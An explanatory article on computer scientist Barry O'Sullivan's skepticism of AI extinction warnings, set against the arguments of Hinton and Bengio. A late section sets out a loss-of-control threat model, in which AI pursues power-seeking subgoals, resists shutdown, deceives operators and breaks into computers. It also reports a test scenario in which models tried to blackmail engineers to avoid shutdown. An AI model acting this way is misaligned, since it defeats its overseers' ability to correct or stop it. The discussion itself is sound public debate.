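# Barry O'Sullivan's skepticism of existential-risk claims about AI

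## The 2023 warnings and O'Sullivan's public record

Barry O'Sullivan, a professor of computer science at University College Cork, argues that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are irresponsible and distract from harm AI is already doing. He favours regulation and accepts that some work on the long-term risks is needed, but he considers climate change the more pressing threat to humanity.

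O'Sullivan has made this case mainly in short interviews with Irish newspapers, websites and radio programmes, most of them in the months after two public appeals in spring 2023. Those appeals raised, among other things, existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. O'Sullivan contrasts this with present harms, meaning the damage AI already does or enables, such as biased decisions, covert surveillance, misinformation and harm to mental health. He connects the two through the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction takes attention or effort away from present harms.

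### The two appeals

Both appeals followed a rush of new products. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *AI 2023*, written for the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, O'Sullivan likened ChatGPT to a big sibling of a smartphone's predictive text that works on whole passages instead of guessing one word. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023.

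The first appeal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter. The institute is a non-profit campaign group led by Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and the press began covering it on 29 March. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

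The signatories also asked developers and policymakers for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, audits and certification, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research. Someone who cared only about present harms could support much of this. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The signatories asked whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to automate away all jobs, whether to build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Their first footnote cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a standard work on existential risk, alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the harms of large language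 models.

The Irish Times reported in *Elon Musk and other tech experts call for ‘pause’ on advanced AI* that more than 1,100 people had signed within hours, and that none of the first thousand identified as an OpenAI employee. It added that Musk was among the institute's biggest funders. By 5 May there were 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Musk; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; and the author Yuval Noah Harari. Two academics at Irish universities are on the institute's list of prominent signatories, the mathematician Stefan Sint of Trinity College Dublin and Don MacElroy, an emeritus professor of chemical engineering at University College Dublin.

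The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the second appeal, the extinction statement of 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not propose a pause, a law or a timetable. The Irish Times report, *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’*, noted that the statement "did not clarify what they think may become extinct".

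Unlike the pause letter, this warning had the signatures of the heads of the leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Altman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had left Google that same month to speak about the technology's dangers. O'Sullivan has since asked more than once why people who believe such a warning keep building and selling the product.

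The fear of extinction mostly concerns machines more capable than any that existed in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. In his RTÉ article, O'Sullivan ranked AI systems from narrow ones that do one task well, such as navigation or film recommendation, through general-purpose ones that do many, up to AGI, which could do everything a human can "and with far greater reliability". That reliability requirement makes his definition stricter than the usual one. People who agree about what present systems can do can still disagree about how far off AGI is because they define it differently.

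### O'Sullivan's work in AI

O'Sullivan has worked in AI since the 1990s. He specializes in constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet (for example, that no student has two exams in the same hour) and the software searches for one that meets them all. This branch of AI is older than the machine learning that produced ChatGPT and quite separate from it. He is a former president of the European Artificial Intelligence Association and a fellow of its American counterpart, so he is a senior figure in the discipline, though he does not build the systems in dispute. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at the same university, is a different person.

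O'Sullivan's policy work is at least as relevant, because when he says that attention should go to bias, transparency and accountability, he is defending a programme he helped to draw up. According to his University College Cork page, he became vice-chair of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI in July 2018 and held the post until 2020. The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019 and a set of policy and investment recommendations that June. The journalist Kenneth Fox reports in *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor* that much of the group's work informed the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. O'Sullivan also sits on the Irish Government's AI Advisory Council and, according to gov.ie's *Barry O’Sullivan*, represents the EU at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body.

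The Irish public is less familiar with O'Sullivan's work on military AI. A biography from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) mentions several "Track II" efforts on AI in defence and intelligence. Track II diplomacy is informal contact between experts and former officials, who can say things that governments will not say to one another. O'Sullivan also served as an expert for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), a Dutch government initiative. According to HCSS, the commission began in 2023 and ended its work in September 2025. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists him among the experts, a separate group from the commissioners. Two of the commissioners, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the pause letter.

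O'Sullivan described this work to the AI committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, on 21 April 2026. According to the automatic transcript in VideoParliament's *Paul Murphy* (2026), he told the committee that he had "spent the last ten years trying to hold back the use of AI" in warfare, and that AI systems should never make decisions about people's lives. He said that every military person he had met wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons that target humans and on fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He thought the world lacked a forum to force the debate, and he doubted that the United Nations would provide one. In another part of the hearing, transcribed in VideoParliament's *Darren O'Rourke Urges Ireland to Tighten AI Risk Rules* (2026), he pointed out that the AI Act does not address military and national security matters.

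In his opening statement, as previewed in the Irish Examiner's *Approach the topic of AI with 'considerable cynicism', expert says*, O'Sullivan urged nations to agree limits before military systems "become so commonly used as to make future limitation impractical". This precautionary argument is similar in form to the one for a pause, except that armies already use the systems he has in mind. He is skeptical about extinction but still has concerns about where AI is going.

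### Before and after ChatGPT

O'Sullivan was skeptical of existential-risk claims before the 2023 warnings. In September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT was released, the journalist Jason Walsh interviewed him for a Business Post (2021) feature on why thinking machines had never arrived. O'Sullivan said that the founders of the field in the 1950s had been optimistic partly because they did not know of the computational obstacles ahead, and that the difficulty grows as one tries to improve a system. He distinguished narrow or "weak" AI, which recognises faces or recommends things, from "strong" AI, or AGI. Some people, he said, thought AGI too distant to be worth discussing, and then there were "the Elon Musks of the world talking about the existential threat to humanity". He added, "Most in the field think it is a fiction", and said it was no longer even what the field was working on.

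O'Sullivan was reporting his colleagues' opinion there, and the article gives no survey or count to support it. It was already doubtful as a description of the whole field. By the spring of 2023 OpenAI was openly planning for AGI, and the pause letter quoted its statement on the subject. O'Sullivan's technical objection in 2021 was that systems that learn from data lack common sense because they have no causal model of the world, and that this would become a serious problem as people came to expect common-sense reasoning from them. He did not say then that AGI was impossible.

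O'Sullivan also said a good deal about present harms in the same interview. He recalled reading a 1980s paper that described databases as a harmful new technology that would bring bias. He said automation in manufacturing had not caused a catastrophic fall in employment, but wages had stagnated, and the real issue was whether people got a fair share of the benefits. He also repeated a line from one of his talks, "it's not artificial intelligence we need to worry about, it's real stupidity". In 2021 he treated talk of existential threat as an eccentricity of a few famous people and did not yet claim that it was a harmful distraction.

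His first reaction to the pause letter is unknown. RTÉ Radio 1's Morning Ireland interviewed him about an open letter calling for powerful AI systems to be suspended, almost certainly the pause letter. But the only known trace of the broadcast is an undated caption beside an audio player in his November 2023 RTÉ article, and it includes nothing he said.

On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter made the news, Walsh (2023) argued in *The call for an AI halt disguises the real problems with tech*, on the Irish site TechCentral, that AGI was no closer than before, that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and that the exaggeration hid the technology industry's growing power. Some of this resembles what O'Sullivan said later, and Walsh interviewed him before and after. But the column is Walsh's own opinion and does not quote him, so it does not fill the gap in O'Sullivan's public record.

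### Statements from May 2023 to April 2026

From the extinction statement onwards the record is much fuller. The main items are these:

- 31 May 2023: a post on Twitter, the day after the extinction statement.
- 1 June 2023: an interview about the statement with Silicon Republic, an Irish technology news site.
- About 1 June 2023: an RTÉ podcast on the claim that AI could lead to extinction, announced in the Insight Centre's *Barry O’Sullivan talks to the RTÉ podcast about AI* (2023).
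- 17 September 2023: a general interview about AI with Fox for BreakingNews.ie.
- 13 October 2023: a TechCentral interview on the year's progress in AI, by Walsh (2023), in *Thinking about thinking machines*.
- 5 November 2023: The Anton Savage Show on Newstalk radio, days after the first AI Safety Summit in Britain, in the report by Wilson (2023), in *'Relax': People's worst fears about AI are 'not going to happen'*.
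- 16 November 2023: his own article for RTÉ, on the day of a television programme in which he appeared.
- 5 April 2024: an Irish Examiner item, occasion unknown.
- 9 April 2024: the Moncrieff programme on Newstalk, under the title *Are we over catastrophizing AI?* (Newstalk, 2024).
- Early November 2025: an interview ahead of an AI conference at UCC, the Irish Examiner's *Climate change a bigger threat to humanity than 'science fiction' predictions*.
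- 4 November 2025: a keynote to business leaders, the subject of University College Cork's *AI optimism has turned into an over-hyping of the technology* (2025).
- 21 April 2026: evidence to the Oireachtas committee on AI.

University College Cork's press log, *Media coverage*, gives the dates of the Silicon Republic interview and the BreakingNews.ie interview, which at least two other outlets also carried. It lists the Irish Examiner item of April 2024 by title and date only. Seven of the twelve items are from 2023, so most of what O'Sullivan is known to have said on the subject concerns the AI of that year.

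Some of the wording attributed to O'Sullivan is not quite his. In the headline of the BreakingNews.ie interview, he calls "fearmongering" irresponsible, but in the text he refers to "hype and scaremongering" and applies "irresponsible" to the statement that AI poses an existential threat. Silicon Republic wrote that his tweet called the narrative irresponsible because superhuman AI does not exist yet, but that reason does not appear in the tweet, which the site reproduces. The Irish Examiner published its account of his parliamentary evidence before the hearing, so its quotations come from what he planned to say.

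A new round of the argument began in Ireland soon afterwards, when the Irish Examiner published Brennan's (2026) report, *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’*, on 6 June 2026. In September the same paper ran Kate Devlin's (2026) *Expert Q&A*, in which the King's College London professor addressed claims by Anthropic researchers and whether AI could kill off humanity within the decade. A week later the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that media coverage left the public short of answers. On 14 November, as EU leaders debated regulation, Burne (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, reported Hinton's warning about what would happen if people cannot control AI.

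O'Sullivan made no known comment during these months. He may have commented in June, since the summary of Brennan's report attributes the criticism of Anthropic to unnamed "Irish experts".

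## O'Sullivan's argument against extinction warnings

O'Sullivan argues that AI is nowhere near the abilities that the worst scenarios require, that the companies issuing extinction warnings do not act as if they believe them, that humanity faces more pressing dangers, and that the warnings draw attention from present harms. None of his known interviews contains all four claims, and he has qualified several of them, so his position is milder than phrases like "totally nuts" suggest.

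### Capability

O'Sullivan made the first claim most fully in October 2023, when he told Walsh that ChatGPT and similar systems were "technologically amazing advances" but "can't reason, they can't really do mathematics" and have no real understanding of the world. He said AGI was "still science fiction in my view" and would remain so for a long time. He granted that AI had moved beyond systems that could do only one thing, such as play chess.

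In *ChatGPT is not your friend*, an undated Irish Examiner article apparently from 2025, O'Sullivan explained what he means by a lack of understanding. A large language model learns which sequences of words tend to occur together, so it can write a plausible answer on almost any subject. But it has no understanding of whether the answer is true, and so it sometimes produces made-up information. O'Sullivan called such systems "stochastic parrots", a term from the 2021 paper that the pause letter also cites. He also compared them to Dan Clancy, a character in the television comedy *Killinaskully* who sits at the bar, answers any question earnestly and makes up a few details.

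If this is right, people overrate chatbots because of their fluent writing. According to Wilson, O'Sullivan said on Newstalk in November 2023 that the systems "give the illusion of intelligence" and lack even a pet's understanding of the world. Two months earlier, he had told Fox that most AI systems "are not as smart as your pet dog". Dogs can't write essays, so the comparison works only if intelligence means understanding the world rather than skill at particular tasks.

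The limits of today's systems do not show how good later ones will be, so O'Sullivan needs a reason to expect slow progress. He has offered two. In 2023 he told Fox that AI had already been trained on all the available information and that there was not much more to learn, which implies that developers cannot keep improving their systems by feeding them more text. In November 2025 he told the Irish Examiner that the technologies "just aren't showing progress" towards superintelligence, "certainly not in 20 years, maybe not even 100". He was answering Hinton, who thought it could arrive in as little as five years. The newspaper printed no measurement or forecast to support either of O'Sullivan's figures.

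He also doubts that AI can have purposes of its own, which many extinction scenarios require. On 13 February 2024 he gave evidence to the Irish parliament's committee on children (Oireachtas, *Protection of Children in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Senator Tom Clonan asked whether AI could have moral agency and whether it was on a benign or a malign path. O'Sullivan replied that the technology is "just a lump that has a battery", and that ethics comes in when people use it. He described AI as an amplifier and objected to talk of it as something that exists on its own. He had told Fox that calling AI an existential threat is irresponsible because its developers are responsible for how people use it.

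Amara's law, which O'Sullivan likes to cite, fits less comfortably with his long forecast. It holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. In the interview with Fox he used it to warn against hype, but he told the children's committee that, for all the hype, people risked underestimating what AI would do in the longer term. He gave the examples of Facebook, which Mark Zuckerberg began in college without knowing what it would become, and American manufacturing policy in the 1970s, which he argued had led in the long term to "Trumpism" and a fragmented society. O'Sullivan can consistently expect social upheaval on that scale without expecting superintelligence. But someone who accepts Amara's law should be wary of saying what AI will not do in the next hundred years.

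### Sincerity

O'Sullivan's second claim is that the people giving the warnings do not act as if they believe them. In September 2023 he told Fox that it was "totally nuts" to say AI threatens human existence, and that if the people saying so believed it, "you would think they would try to turn off these technologies". A month later he asked Walsh why AI was available to the public if it was an existential threat. He returned to the point before the children's committee in February 2024, after big AI companies had asked for regulation. Silicon Republic had reported one such request, Altman's appeal to the US Congress, in May 2023. According to the Oireachtas record, O'Sullivan called the requests regrettable and said the companies "did not go home and turn off their AI systems" but upgraded them and made more.

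O'Sullivan argues that people who thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it, so those who continue do not believe it might. This follows only if stopping would reduce the danger, which the companies dispute. The argument also does not apply to people such as Hinton, who had no AI product to shut down when he signed the extinction statement.

O'Sullivan has suggested why people might give a warning they do not believe. Some, he told Fox, "don't want to be caught on the wrong side of history" or to be part of an "Oppenheimer moment", a reference to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. This explanation weakens the charge of insincerity a little, because nobody needs to worry about being remembered as an Oppenheimer unless a catastrophe is possible. A developer who put the chance at one in a hundred might sign the statement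 and still carry on working. O'Sullivan has also pointed to commercial motives, but as a reason for hype in general, not for extinction warnings in particular. A company with a large language model, he told Walsh, is "going to say LLMs are the foundation of the future".

O'Sullivan's claim about sincerity is separate from his other three. If the chief executives are insincere, as he claims, their signatures are weaker evidence of the danger, but the danger could still be real. They could also be sincere but mistaken about the technology.

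### Priority

The day after the extinction statement, O'Sullivan posted on Twitter that he agreed with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. He wrote that the risks to humanity were arguably those in the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which governments adopted in 2015. Speaking to Silicon Republic, he singled out "climate change, global poverty, and the protection of human rights", and said that statements about existential threats from AI were "tone-deaf" by comparison.

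Since then he has mostly compared AI with climate change alone. In his November 2023 article for RTÉ he wrote that "the clear and present danger comes from climate change rather than artificial general intelligence". Floods and damage to food production have already begun, whereas he thought it debatable whether AGI would ever exist. He added that AI can help address climate change. Researchers in computational sustainability have used it for almost two decades to design climate policies, manage fisheries and plan the use of natural resources. He therefore wanted people to see AI as a tool against the greatest threat to humanity, not as the threat itself. In 2025 he again told the Irish Examiner that climate change was the "much more immediate" doomsday scenario.

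O'Sullivan ranks risks by whether they are certain and already hurting people, while the signatories rank them by whether they could end humanity. Poverty belongs high on his list even though it does not threaten the species. People can accept his list and still think that a small chance of extinction deserves serious effort.

O'Sullivan's ranking of AI below climate change also depends on superintelligence being far off. Climate change is plainly the more immediate danger if superintelligence is a century away, but if Hinton's estimate of five years is right, the argument from immediacy would favour work on AI.

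### Distraction

O'Sullivan first made the distraction claim in June 2023, when he told Silicon Republic that the existential-threat narrative "distracts from the important and real issues around the deployment of AI technologies". He repeated it to Fox that September and in his RTÉ article in November. His wording was slightly different in the evidence he prepared for the parliamentary AI committee in April 2026. According to the Irish Examiner's preview, he planned to say that people often hear about extreme risks while "inadequate focus is dedicated to clear and present dangers". That could be true even if talk of extinction drew no attention away from present harms, because they might be neglected for other reasons. The extreme risks now included mass unemployment and a fundamental transformation of society as well as extinction.

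Whether extinction warnings are true does not settle whether they distract people from present harms such as bias and surveillance. The capability claim still matters, because such a distraction is much easier to justify if the danger is real and near. O'Sullivan has given examples of neglected problems but no measure of the attention they received before and after the warnings.

He also complains that the warnings do direct damage. He told Walsh that communication about AGI and existential threats was "bordering on the irresponsible", because people sense that something has changed but do not know enough about the technology to see its limits. In April 2024 he repeated the complaint at an Irish Medical Organisation conference. The Irish Examiner's *'Irresponsible narrative' over AI's harmful effects is misleading, doctors told* quotes him as calling the narrative that AI is harmful "misleading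 and silly". That claim is much broader than his usual complaint, and hard to reconcile with the harms he had described to the children's committee seven weeks earlier.

### The present harms

The harms O'Sullivan mentions have different causes. Bias, which he named in June 2023 and again in April 2026, usually comes from data. A system that learns from past decisions also learns whatever prejudice shaped them. If an employer mostly hired men, software trained on its records may mark women down at every firm that buys it. In his RTÉ article, O'Sullivan wrote that AI systems have amplified gender and racial biases, often because of hidden biases in the training data. He also called such systems brittle because people can fool them with carefully worded queries.

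Bias is harder to correct when nobody can say how a system reached its decision. O'Sullivan told Silicon Republic that decisions made with AI must be fair, transparent and accountable. He told the children's committee that users should be able to ask why a company is showing them something, which is technically a "surprisingly difficult problem", and that there must be a way to seek redress. According to the Oireachtas record, he complained that Irish online safety law makes an injured person wait in line with everyone else, although these technologies could harm 200 million people "in a heartbeat".

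O'Sullivan objects to facial recognition on grounds of consent, and told Fox that the problem is surveillance without people's knowledge. When police scan a crowd in real time, they examine everyone in it, so most of the people who lose privacy are innocent. He expected European law to forbid real-time scanning but still let police search recorded images afterwards. He told Walsh that it was hard to judge how AI companies treat users' data because they do not publish ethical reviews or assessments of the effect on fundamental rights.

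O'Sullivan traces the harms of social media to how platforms make money, which he explained most fully to the children's committee. Platforms profit when people engage with what they see, so they use recommender systems, the AI that chooses what each user sees next, to hold people's attention. Much of what holds people's attention is bad for them. He called this a "value alignment problem", meaning that the companies' business models and algorithms do not match the well-being of society. Researchers who worry about extinction use the same term for the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. According to the Oireachtas record, O'Sullivan knew of no regulator anywhere that held companies to account for this mismatch. Children are especially exposed because platforms do not seriously check their users' ages. He did not put all the blame on the companies, since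 ordinary people make much of the "very poisonous" content. In his prepared evidence of April 2026, he named mental health and AI-enabled social media among the neglected dangers.

Other harms come from how easy AI makes things. O'Sullivan told the children's committee that the purpose of any technology is to remove friction, and that some friction is useful. A teenager with a computer and an internet connection can now reach a worldwide audience. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a nude that is often impossible to recognise as fake. The same ease worried him about elections, and he made an alarming forecast of his own, though about something already possible. Three billion people were due to vote over the following year, and according to the Oireachtas record he expected an "insane amount" of AI to be generating deepfakes, or convincing fabrications, by the hour if not the minute.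 He predicted that within six months politicians would be extremely concerned and the debate about AI would be very different.

More recently, O'Sullivan has written about chatbots and mental illness. In *ChatGPT is not your friend*, he explained that users can steer a conversation towards the answer they want, because the system looks for a response that will satisfy them. This is helpful when they want a recipe for roast chicken, but the chatbot may also confirm a paranoid delusion or conspiracy theory that no well-meaning person would. People also tend to credit chatbots with human qualities, which researchers call the ELIZA effect after a 1966 chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. O'Sullivan noted that there was no clinical literature yet on "AI psychosis". In April 2026, according to VideoParliament's automatic transcript, he told the AI committee that more and more people were suffering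 forms of psychosis after using AI systems.

In the same article he linked this harm to exaggeration about AI, writing that talk of systems "approaching superhuman capabilities" can give chatbots "a god-like status in the minds of vulnerable users". This makes hype a partial cause of this harm as well as a distraction from it. The point applies at least as much to companies that advertise their products as nearly superhuman as to people who warn about such systems.

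O'Sullivan is less worried about jobs. He told Fox that AI would take over tasks within jobs without eliminating them, and that when buses and trains replaced stagecoaches, the stagecoach drivers learnt to drive the new vehicles. As in 2021, he was more concerned about who gains. He said that it is usually the owners, and that the resentment of people who feel left behind helped figures like Donald Trump.

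### Qualifications and changes

In a November 2023 article for RTÉ, O'Sullivan wrote that he strongly believed the distant risks need attention as well as the immediate ones, and he made the distraction claim in the same sentence. His complaint there is about the balance of attention between the two. He also conceded, as he does not in his interviews, that AGI systems, if they came, would bring a variety of risks, including the extreme case of an existential threat to humanity. Two months earlier he had called it "totally nuts" to say that the technology threatens human existence. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns possible future systems and the second only present ones.

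In November 2025 O'Sullivan went further, telling the Irish Examiner that doomsday scenarios were "interesting thought experiments" and that talking about them was "in a sense" a good thing because it "focuses the mind" on making sure they do not happen. He said he was not "poo-pooing" Hinton, but thought Hinton was far more negative than the situation required. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the view that such warnings are irresponsible. If talking about doomsday helps prevent it, O'Sullivan can still argue that there is too much such talk, but he then needs some idea of how much is enough.

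O'Sullivan qualified his argument in a different way before the AI committee in April 2026. According to VideoParliament's transcript, he said that regulators know how to handle medical devices, and that the big challenge for the EU's AI Act is large language models and other general-purpose systems, which could do real harm. He also mentioned terrorists who use AI, and astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support for a cause. He warned that the people most likely to turn AI against others do not care about the law. None of this requires superintelligence, so his claim that AGI is far away is an argument against the fear that machines will take over, but not against the fear that people will use weaker systems to cause a catastrophe. The one-sentence extinction statement did not distinguish between these risks.

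His view of military AI has also become more urgent. In February 2024, according to the Oireachtas record, he told the children's committee that armies were very cautious about lethal autonomous weapons and that he did not think such weapons would ever exist. In April 2026 Paul Murphy, a member of the AI committee, asked him about reports that Israel had used AI to pick targets in Gaza after finding it about 90% accurate. According to VideoParliament's transcript, O'Sullivan answered that this was not responsible use and that neither 90% nor 99% accuracy is good enough when lives are at risk. His earlier forecast may still hold for weapons that choose and attack targets entirely on their own, but armies can misuse AI long before they have such weapons.

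His account of what AI can do has changed less. In February 2024 he told the children's committee that "major obstacles still exist to building systems that really compete" with human abilities, and the evidence he prepared in April 2026 contained a nearly identical sentence. According to University College Cork, he told a business audience in November 2025 that generative AI systems are "at their core, text prediction systems" with no understanding or common sense. The quoted remarks do not repeat his 2023 statement that such systems cannot reason or do mathematics.

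## The case for the warnings and its replies to O'Sullivan

No signatory of the extinction statement is known to have published a reply to O'Sullivan by name. The Irish Examiner asked Hinton for a comment when it ran O'Sullivan's criticism of him on 3 November 2025, but printed none. The closest to a direct exchange came before either appeal, in March 2023, when O'Sullivan talked with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, on an offshoot of the RTÉ programme *Upfront*. According to the Insight Centre's *Professor Barry O'Sullivan discusses the rise of AI on RTE's Upfront* (2023), O'Sullivan saw AI as something that people design and control. Bostrom was eager for its benefits but warier, and thought it might advance faster than people expected and perhaps exceed human intelligence.

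Signatories have, however, answered much the same arguments when other people made them. Two of the most prominent are Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### Hinton and Bengio

The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of AI, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within three decades at 10–20%. In July 2025, he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, according to a session summary in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). The figures measure different things, since a catastrophe could leave survivors, but both imply that humanity will probably avoid the outcome.

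In April 2026, on the day O'Sullivan gave evidence to the Oireachtas AI committee, Hinton told a conference in Geneva that it was unclear whether humanity could coexist with superintelligent AI, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). In October, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

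In November Hinton took part in a summit of EU leaders in Dublin, where the other guest was Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) reports that the discussion was as much about building up a European AI industry as about developing the technology responsibly. Burne reported Hinton's message that humanity could be "toast" if it cannot control AI. That warning is conditional, since Hinton is urging governments to act, which would be pointless if he thought the outcome was settled.

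Bengio signed both appeals and set out the reasoning at greater length in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). In it he went through the objections he had met in a year of debates, many of them with his friend Yann LeCun, whose side O'Sullivan had taken on Twitter. He conceded that the chatbots of the time did not reason or plan as well as people and that AGI might be decades away. But most AI researchers, himself included, had also thought that something as capable as ChatGPT was decades away. Because laws and treaties take years to put in place, he would not wait until it was clear when AGI would arrive. He thought that anyone who says there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence, given what is at stake.

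### How people could lose control

The danger that Hinton and Bengio describe begins with systems more capable than people. Bengio judges capability by results. He argues that if a system solves problems better than human experts do, the danger is the same whether or not it has "true" intelligence or consciousness, and even if it "just" predicts the next word. This directly answers O'Sullivan's description of chatbots as text predictors, although that description could still be a good reason to doubt that such systems will ever solve problems so well.

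Bengio thinks it would be enough for AI to match the best AI researchers, even if it did not yet match every other human ability. A company that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies nonstop to build better systems. He thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might then take only months.

The next step in the argument is that a system may pursue something other than what people want. O'Sullivan told the children's committee that the technology is a lump with a battery, and in a sense Hinton agrees, because he says the goals come from people. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton as saying that the systems' "main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them". But a system may work out subgoals of its own. Almost any long task goes better if the system keeps running and has more money, computing power and influence,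 so it could come to seek these things even though nobody told it to.

Bengio argues that people cannot write down everything they would object to, so they give an AI system a goal and an approximate list of limits. This works if the goal is easy to reach within the limits, but if it is hard, the system looks for a way to satisfy the letter of the limits and not the spirit, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes. For example, a hypothetical system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list without turning anyone away could make it harder to join the list. Engineers may not foresee this, because they design how a system learns and not what it learns, and the result is too complex for them to understand.

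The last step in the argument is that people could not switch off and repair a faulty AI system as they do other machines. A system that needs to keep running to reach its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, and a sufficiently capable one could deceive its operators, persuade them or break into other computers. Bengio adds that two sides bargain only when neither can be confident of defeating the other. A superintelligence might not need to bargain with people, and it might not need them at all once it controlled robots that could do physical work.

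This argument does not require malice, but it does require every step to hold, and by itself it shows only that the outcome is possible. Bengio acknowledges that experts disagree about loss of control. Hinton has pointed to early signs, such as models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had described such behaviour in spring 2025, in a fictional scenario built as a test, so the episode showed what a model might do under pressure, not what models do in daily use.

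O'Sullivan's objections mainly address the first step. His own account of social media supports the second. A recommender system optimized for engagement at its users' expense has a goal mismatch, though the system is far weaker than anything Hinton has in mind and its owners can still switch it off. O'Sullivan said that most AI systems are not as smart as a pet dog, while Hinton, according to Digital Watch, compares them to a "cute tiger cub". O'Sullivan's comparison is fair for the systems of 2023, but it leaves out Hinton's concern about how powerful later systems will become.

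### Why a sincere developer might carry on

O'Sullivan asks why companies that fear extinction do not turn their systems off. The usual answer, the race argument, is that a developer who stops alone may only give others the lead. Bengio calls this the coordination problem. He writes that if humanity had a single mind, it could decline to run experiments that might produce an uncontrollable AI. But it has many companies and countries, each with its own aims.

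An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two companies are racing to build superintelligence, and each believes the chance of extinction is 8% if it wins and 12% if its rival, which it considers less careful, does. If they are equally likely to win, each puts the overall risk at 10%. A company that drops out guarantees that its rival wins, so by its own estimate it raises the risk to 12%. If both stop, the risk is zero. Each would therefore prefer that both stop, but keeps racing as long as the other does, even though neither is lying about its fears.

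If the race argument is right, companies that continue may still be sincere. The argument also explains why the pause letter's signatories wanted a pause that was verifiable and included every key developer. But the example depends on two assumptions that suit the companies very well: that each is right to think itself the more careful, which cannot be true of both, and that stopping has no effect on the rival. If the second company slowed down once nobody was chasing it, and the danger fell from 12% to 9%, the first company should stop. Bengio himself warns that developers easily convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time.

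A company that cared only about money would also stay in the race, so staying in does not show whether a company's fears are sincere. Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023 and, as The Journal's *'This is a not a thinking machine'* pointed out, announced his own AI company that July. He may have decided to compete because others would not stop, or he may never have meant what he signed. Requests for regulation, which O'Sullivan found regrettable, are just as ambiguous. A frightened company would want rules that bind its rivals too, but a company might also want rules because it hoped they would burden smaller competitors.

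A short pause would not settle the question either. If a company stopped training its models for two weeks to repair a security fault, that would show that one company can stop alone for a while, but the company might have feared nothing worse than a hacking scandal.

*OpenAI safety leader quits amid further expert warning* (Milmo, 2026) reported in October that David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports published with its products. Robinson said he quit because the company's "culture is broken". This gives some support to O'Sullivan's doubts about the company, though it also shows that a person who worries about safety may leave, as O'Sullivan says worried people should.

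### Warnings as marketing

Many Irish critics have a simpler explanation, that the warnings sell the product. On this view, software that might end the world must be very powerful, so customers and investors will want a share in it. In June 2026, as Brennan reported, an expert at Trinity College Dublin called Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could escape human control a "clever marketing trick". In September, the writer Mark O'Connell argued in the Irish Times that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's desire for investment (*For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, 2026).

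The idea that warnings about AI serve as promotion was already current in Ireland in 2023. "If I scare you, you become a better customer," Khurshid Ahmad, a computer scientist at Trinity, told The Journal. He said about 90% of such pronouncements were promotional, though this was his impression rather than a count.

O'Sullivan's own explanation, the fear of being on the wrong side of history, applies only to people who think a disaster is at least possible, whereas people who warn in order to sell need not think so.

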